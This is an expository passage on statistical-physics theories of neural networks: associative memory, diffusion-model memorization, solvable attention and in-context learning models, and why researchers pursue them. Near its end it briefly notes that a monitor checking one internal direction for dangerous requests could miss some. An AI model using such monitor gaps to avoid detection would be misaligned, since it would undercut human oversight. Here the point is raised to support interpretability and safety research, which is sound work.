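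The number of patterns the formula gives also depends strongly on $\beta$. For $N=64$, it falls from about 80 trillion at $\beta=1$ to about 1,800 at the transformer's scaling of $\beta=1/\sqrt N$. The second figure is not a limit for real transformers, because trained queries and keys are not random and may be longer.

### Learning patterns that nobody stored

A memory can also learn if the patterns it receives have something in common. Elena Agliari in Rome, Adriano Barra and their colleagues study networks that receive only noisy examples of each pattern. If each neuron in an example agrees with the pattern with probability $(1+r)/2$, the average of $M$ examples contains a signal of size $r$ and noise of size $\sqrt{(1-r^2)/M}$, so the network needs well over $1/r^2$ examples per pattern. When 60% of the neurons are right, $r=0.2$, and averaging 100 examples leaves errors in about 2% of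 the neurons. This calculation assumes that the examples are already sorted by pattern. Agliari, Barra and others also treated unsorted examples, and called the appearance of the underlying pattern above a critical number of examples "the emergence of a concept", using "emergence" in the physicist's sense.

The group has also revived unlearning, which Hopfield and two coauthors proposed in 1983. Hebb's rule creates unwanted stable states that mix several patterns, and unlearning weakens them. In 2019, Alberto Fachechi, Agliari and Barra compared unlearning to sleep and added a mechanism that strengthens the stored patterns. Their network can hold up to one pattern per neuron. Krotov and Hopfield give the same figure for energies that remove the correlations between patterns.

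At Bocconi, Lucibello, Malatesta and others stored patterns made from hidden features, much like the inputs in the hidden manifold model. Each pattern is $x_i=\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\sum_r F_{ir}c_r\bigr)$, with $D$ fixed features $F_{ir}=\pm1$ and new Gaussian coefficients $c_r$ for every pattern. Averaged over many patterns, the product that Hebb's rule adds to a connection is

$$\langle x_ix_j\rangle\approx\frac{2}{\pi}\,\frac1D\sum_{r=1}^{D}F_{ir}F_{jr}.$$

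These are the connections that Hebb's rule would produce if the features themselves were the patterns. With enough examples and few enough features, the features become stable states even though nobody stored them. The group later found that new mixtures of the same features, which would be errors in Hopfield's model, can also become stable and let the network recover examples it was not trained on.

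Restricted Boltzmann machines connect these memories to generative models. Such a machine has visible units for the data and hidden units, with connections only between the two layers, and it learns a probability distribution from which one can draw new data. Summing over a Gaussian hidden unit $z$ with weights $\boldsymbol\xi$ gives

$$\int dz\,e^{-z^2/2+z\,\boldsymbol\xi\cdot\mathbf s/\sqrt N}\;\propto\;e^{(\boldsymbol\xi\cdot\mathbf s)^2/2N},$$

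which is the contribution of one stored pattern in Hopfield's network. Learning the machine's weights therefore means inferring a memory's patterns from the states it produces.

Thériault's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (academic year 2024/2025), supervised by Daniele Tantari, studies how a student machine learns from data generated by a teacher machine. A student with more hidden units than it needs aligns only some of them with the teacher's. If the teacher's weights are correlated, the student learns them in increasing detail as the data set grows. For dense Hopfield networks under the Nishimori condition, learning is possible in exactly the phase where a network with random stored patterns would be a spin glass. Thériault also shows that the weights of a small trained network are a saddle point of a larger one, and uses this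 to speed up training. *Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory* (2025) covers the same subject.

In his thesis, Thériault motivates part of this work by warning that adversarial attacks could confuse the software that reads traffic signs for self-driving cars. He derives an exact formula for how well the student withstands such attacks at zero temperature. Robustness against an attacker is a different safety problem from a system that pursues the wrong goal.

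### Two transitions in a diffusion model

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. During training, a program adds noise to a real image $\boldsymbol\xi$ until nothing of it remains. After time $t$, the result is

$$\mathbf x(t)=e^{-t}\boldsymbol\xi+\sqrt{\Delta_t}\,\mathbf z,\qquad\Delta_t=1-e^{-2t},$$

where $\mathbf z$ is Gaussian noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and runs the process backward. It needs the score for this, the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density of noisy images, which a neural network estimates. A network that fits $n$ training images perfectly learns the score

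$$\frac{1}{\Delta_t}\Bigl(e^{-t}\sum_{\mu=1}^n a_\mu\boldsymbol\xi^\mu-\mathbf x\Bigr),\qquad a_\mu\propto e^{-\lVert\mathbf x-e^{-t}\boldsymbol\xi^\mu\rVert^2/2\Delta_t}.$$

If all the images have the same length, the $a_\mu$ are the weights of the retrieval step with $\beta=e^{-t}/\Delta_t$, which is about 0.14 at $t=2$ and 5 at $t=0.1$. The backward process is then a gradual associative recall that always ends at a training image.

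Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, find two transitions on the way there. At the earlier one, which they call speciation, the emerging image settles on a class, such as pandas or seashores. Let $\Lambda$ be the variance of the images along the direction in which they vary most, and assume that this direction separates the classes. At time $t$ its contribution has shrunk to $\Lambda e^{-2t}$, while the noise has a variance close to 1. The two are equal at

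$$t_S=\tfrac12\log\Lambda .$$

To test this, Biroli and colleagues stopped the backward process at various times, made two copies of the partly generated image, and let each continue with its own noise. The copies ended in the same class in half of cases when made well before speciation, and always when made well after it. Across five image sets, the predicted $t_S$ ranged from 0.56 to 2.05, but the curves showing how often the copies shared a class looked very similar once time was measured in units of $t_S$.

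At the later transition, collapse, the image starts to move toward one particular training example. A volume argument gives its time. Around each shrunken training image, the noise fills a ball, and early in the backward process the balls overlap so much that no single image stands out. Collapse begins when the total volume of the $n$ balls equals the volume that noisy images from the true distribution would fill. For Gaussian data of variance $\sigma^2$ in $d$ dimensions, this means

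$$n\,\Delta_t^{d/2}=\left(\Delta_t+\sigma^2e^{-2t}\right)^{d/2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad t_C=\frac12\log\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{n^{2/d}-1}\right).$$

Postponing collapse until $t=0.5$, when the noise variance is still 0.63, requires about 9 billion examples in 100 dimensions and around $10^{100}$ in 1,000 dimensions (for $\sigma=1$). Biroli and colleagues also derive collapse from the random energy model, as Lucibello and Mézard did for retrieval. Collapse corresponds to the model's glass transition, and the training images correspond to its frozen states.

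Biroli and colleagues observed collapse in real networks trained on 200 to 2,000 images, at about the predicted times. With more images, their networks were not flexible enough to represent the exact score. Practical models avoid copying because they learn a smoother score, but the researchers warn that smoothing could also disturb speciation, and the model might then produce realistic images with the classes in the wrong proportions.

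Other researchers have extended the theory. According to *Score Shocks* (2026), hierarchical data produce a cascade of speciation transitions, each adding finer detail. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the two criteria to discrete data.

### Generalization first, memorization later

Training usually stops before a network learns the exact score, and a theory of the exact score cannot explain why. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) therefore tracked networks during training in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*. They trained the networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 celebrity photographs, reduced to 32 by 32 gray pixels. At each stage they generated 10,000 images and measured their quality. They counted a generated image as memorized if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

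In a network with 4 million weights, image quality peaked after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number $n$ of training images. The network started copying training images only after about $300n$ steps, or 300,000 steps for 1,000 faces. Stopping training between these two points gives good images without copies. The number of steps needed to reach each point was inversely proportional to the network's width.

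Bonnaire and colleagues found that the training time before memorization began grew in proportion to the number of images, $n$, even when they used the whole training set in every step. All networks had then been trained on each image equally often, so the delay with more images cannot be due only to less frequent training on each one. Above a certain $n$, which depends on the network and the data, the network cannot represent the exact score and does not memorize however long it trains.

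In *First Learn, Then Memorize*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) explain the delay for very wide networks in the lazy regime. They train the network on each image with $m$ different noise samples. The learning problem splits into independent components, and gradient descent learns a component with eigenvalue $\lambda$ in a time of about $nm/(d\lambda)$. Components that describe the overall distribution have eigenvalues of order $nm/d$, so their learning time does not depend on $n$. Components tied to the noise on individual images have eigenvalues of order $m$, so their learning time is of order $n/d$. These smaller eigenvalues are absent when each image has only one noise sample.

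Urfin and colleagues found the same two groups of eigenvalues in ordinary image-generating networks that learn features. A penalty aimed at the small eigenvalues suppressed memorization in these networks, which is stronger evidence for the mechanism than matching timescales alone.

### Why the authors study memorization

Their stated reasons are mostly theoretical. Biroli and colleagues want to know how generative models handle high-dimensional data, and hope that understanding the transitions will improve performance. Bonnaire and colleagues call the change from memorization to generalization "a central challenge for both theory and applications". Urfin and colleagues say there is no rigorous account of how training finds a good score.

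Both later papers cite the fact that leading image generators can reproduce some of their training data as evidence that memorization happens in practice. Neither introduction mentions privacy or copyright, nor does the main text of the 2024 paper. The results could still help with both problems, since early stopping and the new penalty reduce copying. But the 2025 experiments test for memorization by comparing whole images, so they could miss a generated picture that reproduces one person's face against a new background.

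## 2022 to 2026: solvable models of attention and in-context learning

The comparison of attention with associative memory leaves open what an attention layer learns from data. From 2023 on, physicists in Trieste and Lausanne built solvable models in which the student is an attention layer.

### Why sequences needed a new model

In a transformer, each token (a word or word fragment) is represented by a vector of $d$ numbers. An attention layer uses learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value from each vector. It compares queries with keys, converts the results into weights with a function called softmax, and uses the weights to average the values. In "the cup fell off the table and it broke", the vector for "it" should take in information from "cup". Since the comparison ignores word order, models usually add to each vector a second one that encodes the token's position.

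Given the prompt "chat: cat, chien: dog, cheval:", a language model will usually answer "horse". Its weights do not change while it reads the prompt, so it has to infer the task from the two examples. Researchers call this in-context learning.

In the earlier teacher-student models, the label depends on weighted sums of the entries of a single input vector, whereas in attention models it depends on products $\mathbf x_i^\top\mathbf S\,\mathbf x_j$ between tokens, where $\mathbf S$ combines the query and key matrices. Attention uses the same matrices at every position, so a student can learn a relation between words once. If the tokens were instead joined into one long vector, a student with separate weights for each position would have to learn that relation again for every pair of positions.

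### Attention as a Potts model

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model*, asked which statistical patterns a single attention layer can learn. The team, at SISSA, generated artificial sentences from a Potts model, a magnet whose spins can take many values instead of two. Each value stands for a word. The energy of a sentence is

$$E=-\frac12\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}\,\mathbf s_i^\top U\,\mathbf s_j ,$$

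where the vector $\mathbf s_i$ has a 1 for the word at position $i$ and zeros for all others. $J_{ij}$ is the strength of the interaction between two positions, and $U$ describes how well two words go together.

The student sees a sentence with one word hidden and has to predict it, which is also how engineers train some language models. In the Potts model, the probability that the hidden word at position $i$ is $c$ is proportional to

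$$\exp\Bigl(\beta\sum_j J_{ij}\,(U\mathbf s_j)_c\Bigr).$$

An attention layer computes the same expression if its attention weights depend only on the positions and its values only on the words. The attention weights then correspond to $\beta J$ and the value matrix to $U$. Training this "factored" layer to predict hidden words is equivalent to the pseudo-likelihood method, which physicists already used to infer the interactions in a magnet or a protein from data. With enough data, the method finds the true interactions.

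Rende and colleagues trained several networks on 3,000 sentences, each with 20 positions, using a vocabulary of 20 words. A single factored layer reached the lowest possible error and recovered $J$, but a standard one-layer transformer did not. A standard transformer with three layers did better than the one-layer version, but the interactions were not easy to read from its attention weights.

They also used the replica method on a simplified version with Gaussian variables. The error rises with the number of sentences, peaks when there are as many sentences as positions, and then falls. This is the peak known from least squares, but here the noise comes from the sentences themselves rather than from noise added to the labels, because the visible words do not fully determine the hidden one.

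### From position to meaning

Factored attention cannot link "it" to "cup" by meaning, because its attention weights ignore the words. In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (2024), Cui, Behrens and colleagues, including Krzakala and Zdeborová, let the weights depend on both the words and their positions. Prompted by reports that language models acquire new abilities during training, they asked whether such a change is merely fast or a true phase transition.

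In their main example, a sentence $\mathbf x$ consists of two Gaussian tokens. The teacher replaces each token with a weighted average of both, using the weights

$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{softmax}\Bigl(\frac1d\,\mathbf x\,\mathbf w^*\mathbf w^{*\top}\mathbf x^\top\Bigr)+\omega A .$$

The first term is semantic, since it depends on what the tokens contain. If the two tokens have components of 1 and −1 along the teacher's direction $\mathbf w^*$ (in suitable units), the first token gives itself a weight of 0.88 and the other token 0.12. The second term is positional, since the fixed matrix $A$ gives each token a weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on the other. With $\omega=0.3$, the first token's combined weights are about 0.80 and 0.20.

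The student has a single trainable vector $\mathbf w$ in place of the query and key matrices. It adds a fixed vector $\mathbf p$ to the first token and $-\mathbf p$ to the second, so that it can tell the positions apart. Two overlaps describe what it has learned:

$$\theta\propto\frac{\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf w^*}{d},\qquad m=\frac{\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf p}{d}.$$

Cui and colleagues found two important minima of the training loss. At the positional minimum, $m$ is positive and $\theta$ is zero, while at the semantic minimum $\theta$ is positive and $m$ is zero. With few examples per dimension, the positional minimum has the lower loss. Above a critical sample ratio $\alpha_c$, the semantic minimum does, so both overlaps of the best student jump and its test error drops noticeably. The critical ratio grows with $\omega$, because a weaker semantic term takes more data to detect.

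They compared this student with a simpler one that can learn only a fixed weight for each pair of positions. Below $\alpha_c$, the simpler student does better. In all the cases they examined, the attention student does better only at or above $\alpha_c$, once the semantic minimum is the lower one.

The jump concerns the lowest point of the loss, which training may not find. In the main experiments, with 1,000 dimensions, gradient descent started either at the position vector or at the teacher's weights, which would be unavailable in practice. From random starting points, it could reach either minimum or get stuck in another one. The derivation also assumes that a message-passing algorithm converges, which Cui and colleagues have not proved.

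Two students at different minima have learned different rules from the same data. A distribution shift could reveal the difference, but the paper's comparisons all use test sentences from the training distribution.

### Attention matrices of high rank

A student with one vector is much simpler than a real attention head. In a transformer with a fixed number of heads, the rank of each head's attention matrix can grow in proportion to $d$. When it does, overlaps with a few directions no longer describe the matrix.

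Bilinear sequence regression is a simple model for long sequences. The label is a weighted sum of all the components of all $L$ tokens, with no products between tokens. The weights form an $L\times d$ matrix of rank $r$, where $d$ is the dimension of each token. For 1,000 tokens of dimension 1,000, this matrix has a million entries, but if its rank is 10, it has only 19,900 independent parameters. A student that uses the low rank can therefore learn from far fewer examples than one that treats the sequence as a single long vector.

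Attention-indexed models include these products. Their labels depend on $\mathbf x_i^\top\mathbf S\,\mathbf x_j/\sqrt d$, where $\mathbf S$ has high rank. Xu, Sagitova and colleagues (2026) write in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* that earlier work covered the best possible student and the outcome of training, but could solve only the case of one layer with one head and tied weights, $\mathbf S=\mathbf W\mathbf W^\top$.

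Tying the weights affects the eigenvalues of $\mathbf S$. Weight decay penalizes the squared entries of $\mathbf W$, whose sum equals the sum of these eigenvalues. Suppose the data alone would give an eigenvalue $s$, and the student's eigenvalue is the $t\ge0$ that minimizes $(s-t)^2/2+\lambda t$. Then $t$ is $s-\lambda$ if $s$ exceeds $\lambda$, and zero otherwise. Weight decay therefore removes weak features, whereas a penalty on the squared entries of $\mathbf S$ would only shrink them.

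A rough estimate shows how these thresholds can produce a scaling law, in which the error falls as a power of the number $n$ of examples. If the teacher's eigenvalues fall as $i^{-b}$, with $b>1/2$, and the threshold $\lambda$ falls as $1/\sqrt n$, the student learns roughly $\lambda^{-1/b}$ features. The missing features and the noise in the learned ones together contribute an error of order $\lambda^{2-1/b}$, or $n^{-(1-1/(2b))}$. For $b=1$, the total error falls smoothly as $1/\sqrt n$, although the student learns nothing about any one feature until $n$ passes that feature's threshold.

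Xu and colleagues, all at EPFL, studied training on fresh examples. In high dimension, the products between tokens are jointly Gaussian, so a few averages, such as the overlap $\mathrm{Tr}(\mathbf S\mathbf S^*)/d$ between student and teacher, determine the expected loss. This holds even for transformers with several layers and heads, as long as they consist only of attention layers and the number of tokens stays fixed.

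Training is more complicated than the loss because, with tied weights, the rate at which $\mathrm{Tr}(\mathbf S\mathbf S^*)$ changes depends on traces of products of three matrices, such as $\mathrm{Tr}(\mathbf S\mathbf S\mathbf S^*)$. These depend on traces of products of four, and so on, so the equations never close. But Xu and colleagues proved that the error from truncating them falls exponentially with the number of steps kept.

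They also found that how $\mathbf S$ is parameterized affects what the student can learn. A student that adjusts the entries of $\mathbf S$ directly can stay stuck and learn nothing about the teacher. A tied matrix $\mathbf W\mathbf W^\top$ has no negative eigenvalues, which breaks the symmetry that keeps the first student stuck. Under a mild condition, the tied student begins to align with the teacher after on the order of $d^2\log d$ examples, or about 7 million for $d=1{,}000$. With separate query and key matrices, the outcome depends on whether a fast first stage of training breaks the symmetry.

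### How many tasks a model must see

Most theories of in-context learning use linear regression as the task. A prompt contains $L$ examples $(\mathbf x_\ell,y_\ell)$ with $y_\ell=\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf x_\ell$, followed by a new input $\mathbf x_0$, and the model has to predict $\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf x_0$. The vector $\mathbf a$ defines the task and changes from prompt to prompt. Without the softmax, one attention layer predicts

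$$\hat y=\mathbf x_0^\top\mathbf W\mathbf h,\qquad \mathbf h=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}y_\ell\mathbf x_\ell .$$

The vector $\mathbf h$ is Hebb's rule applied to the prompt. Only $\mathbf W$ comes from training on earlier prompts, which researchers call pretraining.

Yue Lu, Mary Letey, Jacob Zavatone-Veth, Anindita Maiti and Cengiz Pehlevan analyzed this model in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2025). They worked at Harvard, outside the European groups, but used the same kind of high-dimensional limit. They asked when a model trained on only $k$ different tasks can solve new ones.

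A short calculation gives the threshold when the number of pretraining prompts is unlimited. Let the task vectors have length one, and let $\mathbf C$ be the average of $\mathbf a\mathbf a^\top$ over the $k$ tasks. For Gaussian inputs, $\mathbf h$ equals $\mathbf a$ plus noise of variance about $1/L$ in each component, so the best matrix is

$$\mathbf W=\mathbf C\Bigl(\mathbf C+\frac1L\mathbf I\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

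For very long prompts, $\mathbf W$ projects $\mathbf h$ onto the space spanned by the training tasks. If the number of training tasks $k$ is less than the input dimension $d$, the projection keeps a fraction $k/d$ of a new task's squared length, and the error is $1-k/d$. If $k$ is at least $d$, the training tasks span the whole space and the error vanishes.

The middle columns of the table give the errors for prompts with ten examples per input dimension. A model that always answers zero has an error of 1.

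| Tasks per input dimension | Seen tasks | New tasks | New tasks, very long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

With few training tasks, the model does well on the tasks it has seen and badly on new ones, which researchers call memorization. The change to solving new tasks is continuous, and even for very long prompts the error curve has a kink at the threshold but no jump.

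The number of prompts also matters, because $\mathbf W$ has about $d^2$ entries and each prompt supplies only one equation for them. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) of Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou solved gradient descent exactly for a model in which every prompt has its own task. Each independent combination of weights approaches its final value exponentially, at a rate that depends on the curvature of the loss along that combination. With half as many prompts as entries in $\mathbf W$, half of the curvatures are zero, and training without weight decay never changes the corresponding combinations.

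Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, studied nonlinear tasks, in which the label is a fixed nonlinear function of $\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf x$. They compared a "kernel learner", which applies fixed nonlinear features before attention, with a "feature learner", which applies attention first and then a learned nonlinear function. All three researchers are at EPFL, and Gu is also at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences.

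The kernel learner needs on the order of $d^k$ examples in each prompt to use the degree-$k$ part of the function. For $d=1{,}000$ and a quadratic part, this is about a million examples. If the function has a linear part, the feature learner can use all degrees with on the order of $d$ examples in the prompt. It also usually needs fewer pretraining prompts. However, the kernel learner can have a lower error on tasks seen in pretraining when there are few of them and pretraining is long enough.

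Most of these predictions rest on the replica method and on Gaussian equivalence, although Gu and colleagues proved how the required prompt length grows. Their new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. They leave out distribution shift, which they note others have tested, because it is not their main focus.

### An abrupt transition in copying

Trained language models contain circuits called induction heads. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head predicts "B". In 2022, Catherine Olsson and others at the AI company Anthropic reported that these circuits form abruptly during training and contribute to in-context learning.

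Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, studied the first half of such a circuit, where each position copies the token before it. They work at the Hebrew University, Harvard, the Jülich research center, Helmholtz Munich and RWTH Aachen. Their student is a single attention layer trained on random sequences, with the preceding token as the label at each position. Two order parameters measure how much the layer attends to all positions equally and how much it attends to the preceding one.

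With softmax attention, the student attends to all positions equally until it has about 300 training sequences. With more, it attends to the preceding token, and the loss drops discontinuously, as in a first-order transition. Without the softmax, the student starts using the context with far fewer sequences, through a continuous transition, and the copying pattern then sharpens gradually. For long sequences of length $L$, softmax attention needs on the order of $L\ln^2L$ training sequences to learn copying, compared with $L^{3/2}$ for linear attention at a fixed vocabulary size.

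Networks trained with the standard optimizer Adam agreed closely with these predictions. With softmax attention, every run reached the predicted minimum, so this jump appeared in ordinary training, unlike the one Cui and colleagues calculated. However, each point on the curve is a separate network trained on a different amount of data, so the experiment does not show a single network changing abruptly during training.

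Other researchers have looked for the advantage of softmax in tasks where only one token in a sequence matters. Dohmatob's *Understanding Softmax Attention Layers* (2025) analyzed such a task with the random energy model. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, by a team from EPFL and Paris that includes Duranthon, Marion, Loureiro and Zdeborová, treated the same kind of problem.

Lavie and colleagues give a safety reason for studying sudden changes. A model that gains capabilities without warning may move into a higher risk class before anyone has prepared for it. They cite Anthropic's policy for managing such risks. They argue that a first-order transition has no precursor and that copying in softmax attention is therefore "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities".

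The argument applies to measurements of the trained network, such as its loss. The paper's calculation shows that the copying solution exists as a local minimum before it becomes the best one, and gives a formula for the number of sequences at which this happens. Someone who knew the task and could examine the loss landscape would therefore have warning of this change.

### Do phase transitions explain emergent abilities?

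The title of Hopfield's 1982 paper uses "emergent" in the physicist's sense when it refers to "emergent collective computational abilities". In 2022, Jason Wei and others used "emergent abilities" to mean abilities that large language models have and smaller ones lack. Cui and colleagues connect the two meanings by modeling an ability that appears during learning as a phase transition in the physical sense.

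Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected in 2023 that some of the reported jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability. As this probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 11%, 35% and 90%. A benchmark that counts only fully correct answers would show almost no progress at first and then a steep rise, even though the model improved steadily.

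This objection does not apply to the jumps in the solvable models, because the overlaps $\theta$ and $m$ describe the weights themselves, and in the copying task the loss drops along with the change in attention. But a jump in an order parameter does not guarantee a jump on a benchmark. A language model learns many things, each perhaps at its own threshold, and the average over them can be as smooth as the scaling law calculated above. A steep benchmark curve is also no evidence of a phase transition, as the ten-token example shows.

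The word "transition" also covers different kinds of change. In linear in-context regression the error falls continuously, while in the positional-semantic model and in softmax copying the best solution changes discontinuously. All three results concern increases in the amount of data or the number of tasks, whereas reports about language models often concern larger models or longer training. A sharp threshold in one of these quantities does not imply one in the others.

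None of these solvable models predicts a jump in a trained language model. Their thresholds depend on a known teacher, a known distribution of tokens and a network with one or two trainable parts. For an ability such as arithmetic, nobody knows what the teacher is or how many of the training texts count as examples. Lavie and colleagues suggest that their formula could become a basis for predicting when copying circuits appear in larger models. They propose next studying a network with two attention layers, the smallest that could contain a whole induction head.

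## 2019 to 2026: how the researchers justify the program

The team that studied copying in attention layers justified its work partly by the danger of capabilities that appear without warning. When leading members of the program explain to other scientists why it matters, in reviews, lectures and position papers, they rarely give such reasons and mostly appeal to scientific understanding.

### Understanding as a goal in itself

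In *What Has Statistical Physics to Say About Machine Learning?*, Zdeborová (2019) asked why engineering isn't enough, given that deep learning already works. She answered that engineers build a tool to meet an objective, such as the best accuracy on ImageNet, while scientists want to know why the tool works. She considered deep learning a revolution in engineering but thought the science of it was still in its infancy.

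Zdeborová's 2020 comment in *Nature Physics* listed open questions that Breiman had asked in 1995, about overfitting, the effective number of parameters and poor local minima. Many of her readers knew machine learning mainly as a tool for physics, a use she had reviewed in 2019 with Carleo and others. She urged them to help explain the tool instead of waiting for other fields to do it. She argued that mathematicians insisted on full rigor and engineers sought a lower test error, which left a need for people who do experiments and build theories simply to understand what is going on.

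She said a theory of deep learning has to combine three ingredients: the network's architecture, the training algorithm and the structure of the data. Networks with many layers do much better in practice than shallow ones, so a theory has to cover depth. Good weights are useless unless an efficient algorithm can find them. With the worst possible data, training even a simple network takes too much computation, so real data must have some property that makes learning feasible.

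In the 2019 talk, Zdeborová had already turned Breiman's question about local minima into a solvable problem. The task is to recover a hidden vector $\mathbf x^*$ of length $\sqrt N$ from noisy products of its components, taken two and three at a time:

$$Y_{ij}=\frac{x_i^*x_j^*}{\sqrt N}+\xi_{ij},\qquad T_{ijk}=\frac{\sqrt2}{N}\,x_i^*x_j^*x_k^*+\xi_{ijk}.$$

Let $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ be the variances of the noise in the pairs and triples. She and her colleagues conjectured that gradient descent with very small steps finds the vector if

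$$\Delta_2<\frac{-\Delta_3+\sqrt{\Delta_3^2+8\Delta_3}}{4}.$$

For $\Delta_3=1$, the limit is 0.5. Gradient descent with added thermal noise succeeds up to $\sqrt{\Delta_3/2}\approx0.71$, and AMP up to 1.

Gradient descent can succeed even when poor minima exist. It first moves toward a particular set of states, where it would get stuck if there were no signal. When the signal is strong enough, there is a downhill path from these states toward $\mathbf x^*$, and poor minima elsewhere don't stop the descent. Zdeborová left open whether the result applies beyond this model.

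### Why a simplified model might explain a real network

Zdeborová defends such models by citing the Ising model of magnetism, in which neighboring spins tend to align. The model leaves out the quantum mechanics of the interactions and the details of any particular material, yet it explains why a magnet loses its magnetization when heated. Mézard recalls in *Spin glass theory and its new challenge* (2023) that such simplification can work because correlations extend so far at a continuous phase transition that many microscopic details stop mattering.

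A neural network may tolerate less simplification, so a theorist has to check which details a model can omit. For Zdeborová, a model should reproduce the main behaviors of the real system, and theorists should improve it when it doesn't. Her example is a network that learns to tell odd from even MNIST digits. In the ordinary teacher-student model, the error has a long plateau, and two students trained independently end up computing the same function. On MNIST, there was no plateau, and two students learned different functions.

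The hidden manifold model reproduced both observations on MNIST, but only when the inputs and the labels depended on the same few latent variables. This comparison with data led the physicists to replace a model they had used for thirty years.

### Minima, depth and structured data

Gabrié and colleagues, who rank good minima and the benefits of depth first, start with the size of modern networks. LeNet-5, an early network for reading documents, had about 61,000 weights, while the language model GPT-3 has about 175 billion. They say a key theoretical question is why such flexible models don't overfit. They also mention practical benefits. For example, if message passing worked for deep networks, it could train networks with discrete weights, which use less energy.

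On depth, their gold standard would be an exact solution for the training of any deep network on data of any structure. Such solutions exist for linear networks, whose units have no nonlinear function. However many layers it has, a linear network computes only a linear function of its input, but its training is nonlinear because the weights of different layers multiply one another. Take two layers with one weight each, equal at the start, and let $a$ be their product. If the best value of the product is $s$, gradient descent gives

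$$\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a).$$

Starting from $a=0.001$, the product reaches half its final value at time 3.5 if $s=1$ and at time 1.9 if $s=2$. A larger linear network therefore learns the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first. Gabrié and colleagues note that children learn concepts in a similar order, starting with broad distinctions and refining them later.

Mézard considers the structure of data the main challenge for spin-glass theory. In *Spin glass theory and its new challenge*, he argues that physicists need a distribution over the "world", his term for all the inputs a network could receive, rather than a single data set. A theory based on one data set might fit only that set, and there would be no probabilities from which to calculate a generalization error. The distribution has to share the essential features of real data and still be simple enough for calculations.

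One such feature, which the hidden manifold model captures, is that data vary in far fewer ways than they have components. Another is correlation over long distances. The word that determines the next word of a text may be pages back, but looking up earlier occurrences of the same preceding words only works for up to a couple of dozen words, because longer sequences have too few matches. Images and texts are also hierarchical. A photograph of a lecture hall contains students, who have heads, which have eyes.

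Adding structure can make a model very hard to solve. Parisi solved the spin glass in which every spin interacts with every other, but nobody has an exact solution for the version in which each spin interacts only with its neighbors on a cubic lattice.

Mézard's conclusion comes closer to a safety argument than anything in the other European texts considered here. He writes that only a solid theory can turn a network's best guess into a statement that people can explain and justify, and "whose worst-case behaviour can be controlled". He also says engineers should train networks to recognize inputs far from their training data and refuse to answer. But the methods he recommends predict typical behavior for a chosen distribution, and he does not explain how they would control the worst case. He then calls emergence, in the physicist's sense, the main challenge. He wants to know how a network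 builds up information from layer to layer and how its many units encode it collectively.

### Emergent abilities and the limits of learning

Zdeborová has used "emergent" in the other sense. In a 2024 Quanta Magazine interview, *The Computer Scientist Who Builds Big Pictures From Small Details*, she called the transition between positional and semantic learning a "baby step" toward understanding how large language models suddenly become able to do arithmetic or answer questions in Greek. So understanding emergent abilities is an explicit motive for at least part of her work.

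Her larger hope is for a "thermodynamics of machine learning". Steam engines drove the Industrial Revolution decades before physicists understood them, and the effort to understand them produced thermodynamics, which has much wider uses. She called the goal probably unreasonable but said she would pursue it anyway.

She also told Quanta Magazine how little is known about when algorithms work. A small child can understand the problem of coloring the points of a network with three colors so that no two connected points match, yet for most algorithms that attempt it, nobody can say when they will succeed. This is a question about reliability, but for a task with a precise definition of a correct answer.

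Loureiro's April 2026 lectures have three parts, covering computational hardness, why very large networks generalize, and feature learning. In the last part, he asks what fundamentally limits an algorithm's ability to find the directions a label depends on. AMP starts to do better than guessing at 0.5 examples per input dimension for the target $z^2-1$, and at about 3.7 for $z_1z_2z_3$. For the sign of $z_1z_2z_3$, no fixed number of examples per dimension is enough.

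An easy term in a multi-index target can help a learner with a hard one. If the label is $z_1^2+\mathrm{sign}(z_1z_2z_3)$, for example, the learner can find $z_1$ from the square and then has only the sign of $z_2z_3$ left to learn. Most of the program's questions, including this one, are about how much data a learner needs to recover a given rule.

### A US paper that lists safety as a reason

In April 2026, fourteen researchers at US institutions published a position paper on the same subject, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026). They predict that a theory of training will emerge, which they call "learning mechanics". It would describe networks through a few aggregate quantities and predict average behavior, as the European physicists try to do. They credit physicists working on deep learning with largely shaping this perspective, and thank Loureiro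 and Zdeborová for feedback. They also draw the same comparison with steam engines and thermodynamics.

The researchers give scientific, practical and safety reasons for seeking a theory of learning. On safety, they write that AI will probably need some regulation and that it is difficult to regulate a technology nobody can clearly describe. A theory that identifies the relevant variables could help make AI systems more reliable and easier to oversee and control. If AI systems eventually do this research themselves, people will still need a theory that humans can follow, unless they trust the systems to police themselves.

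Simon and colleagues expect part of the benefit to come through mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to identify the internal mechanisms of trained networks. Researchers in that field often assume that a concept corresponds to one direction in a network's internal activity. A theory of training could establish when this is true. If it were false for the concept of a dangerous request, for example, a monitor that checked only one direction could miss some dangerous requests.

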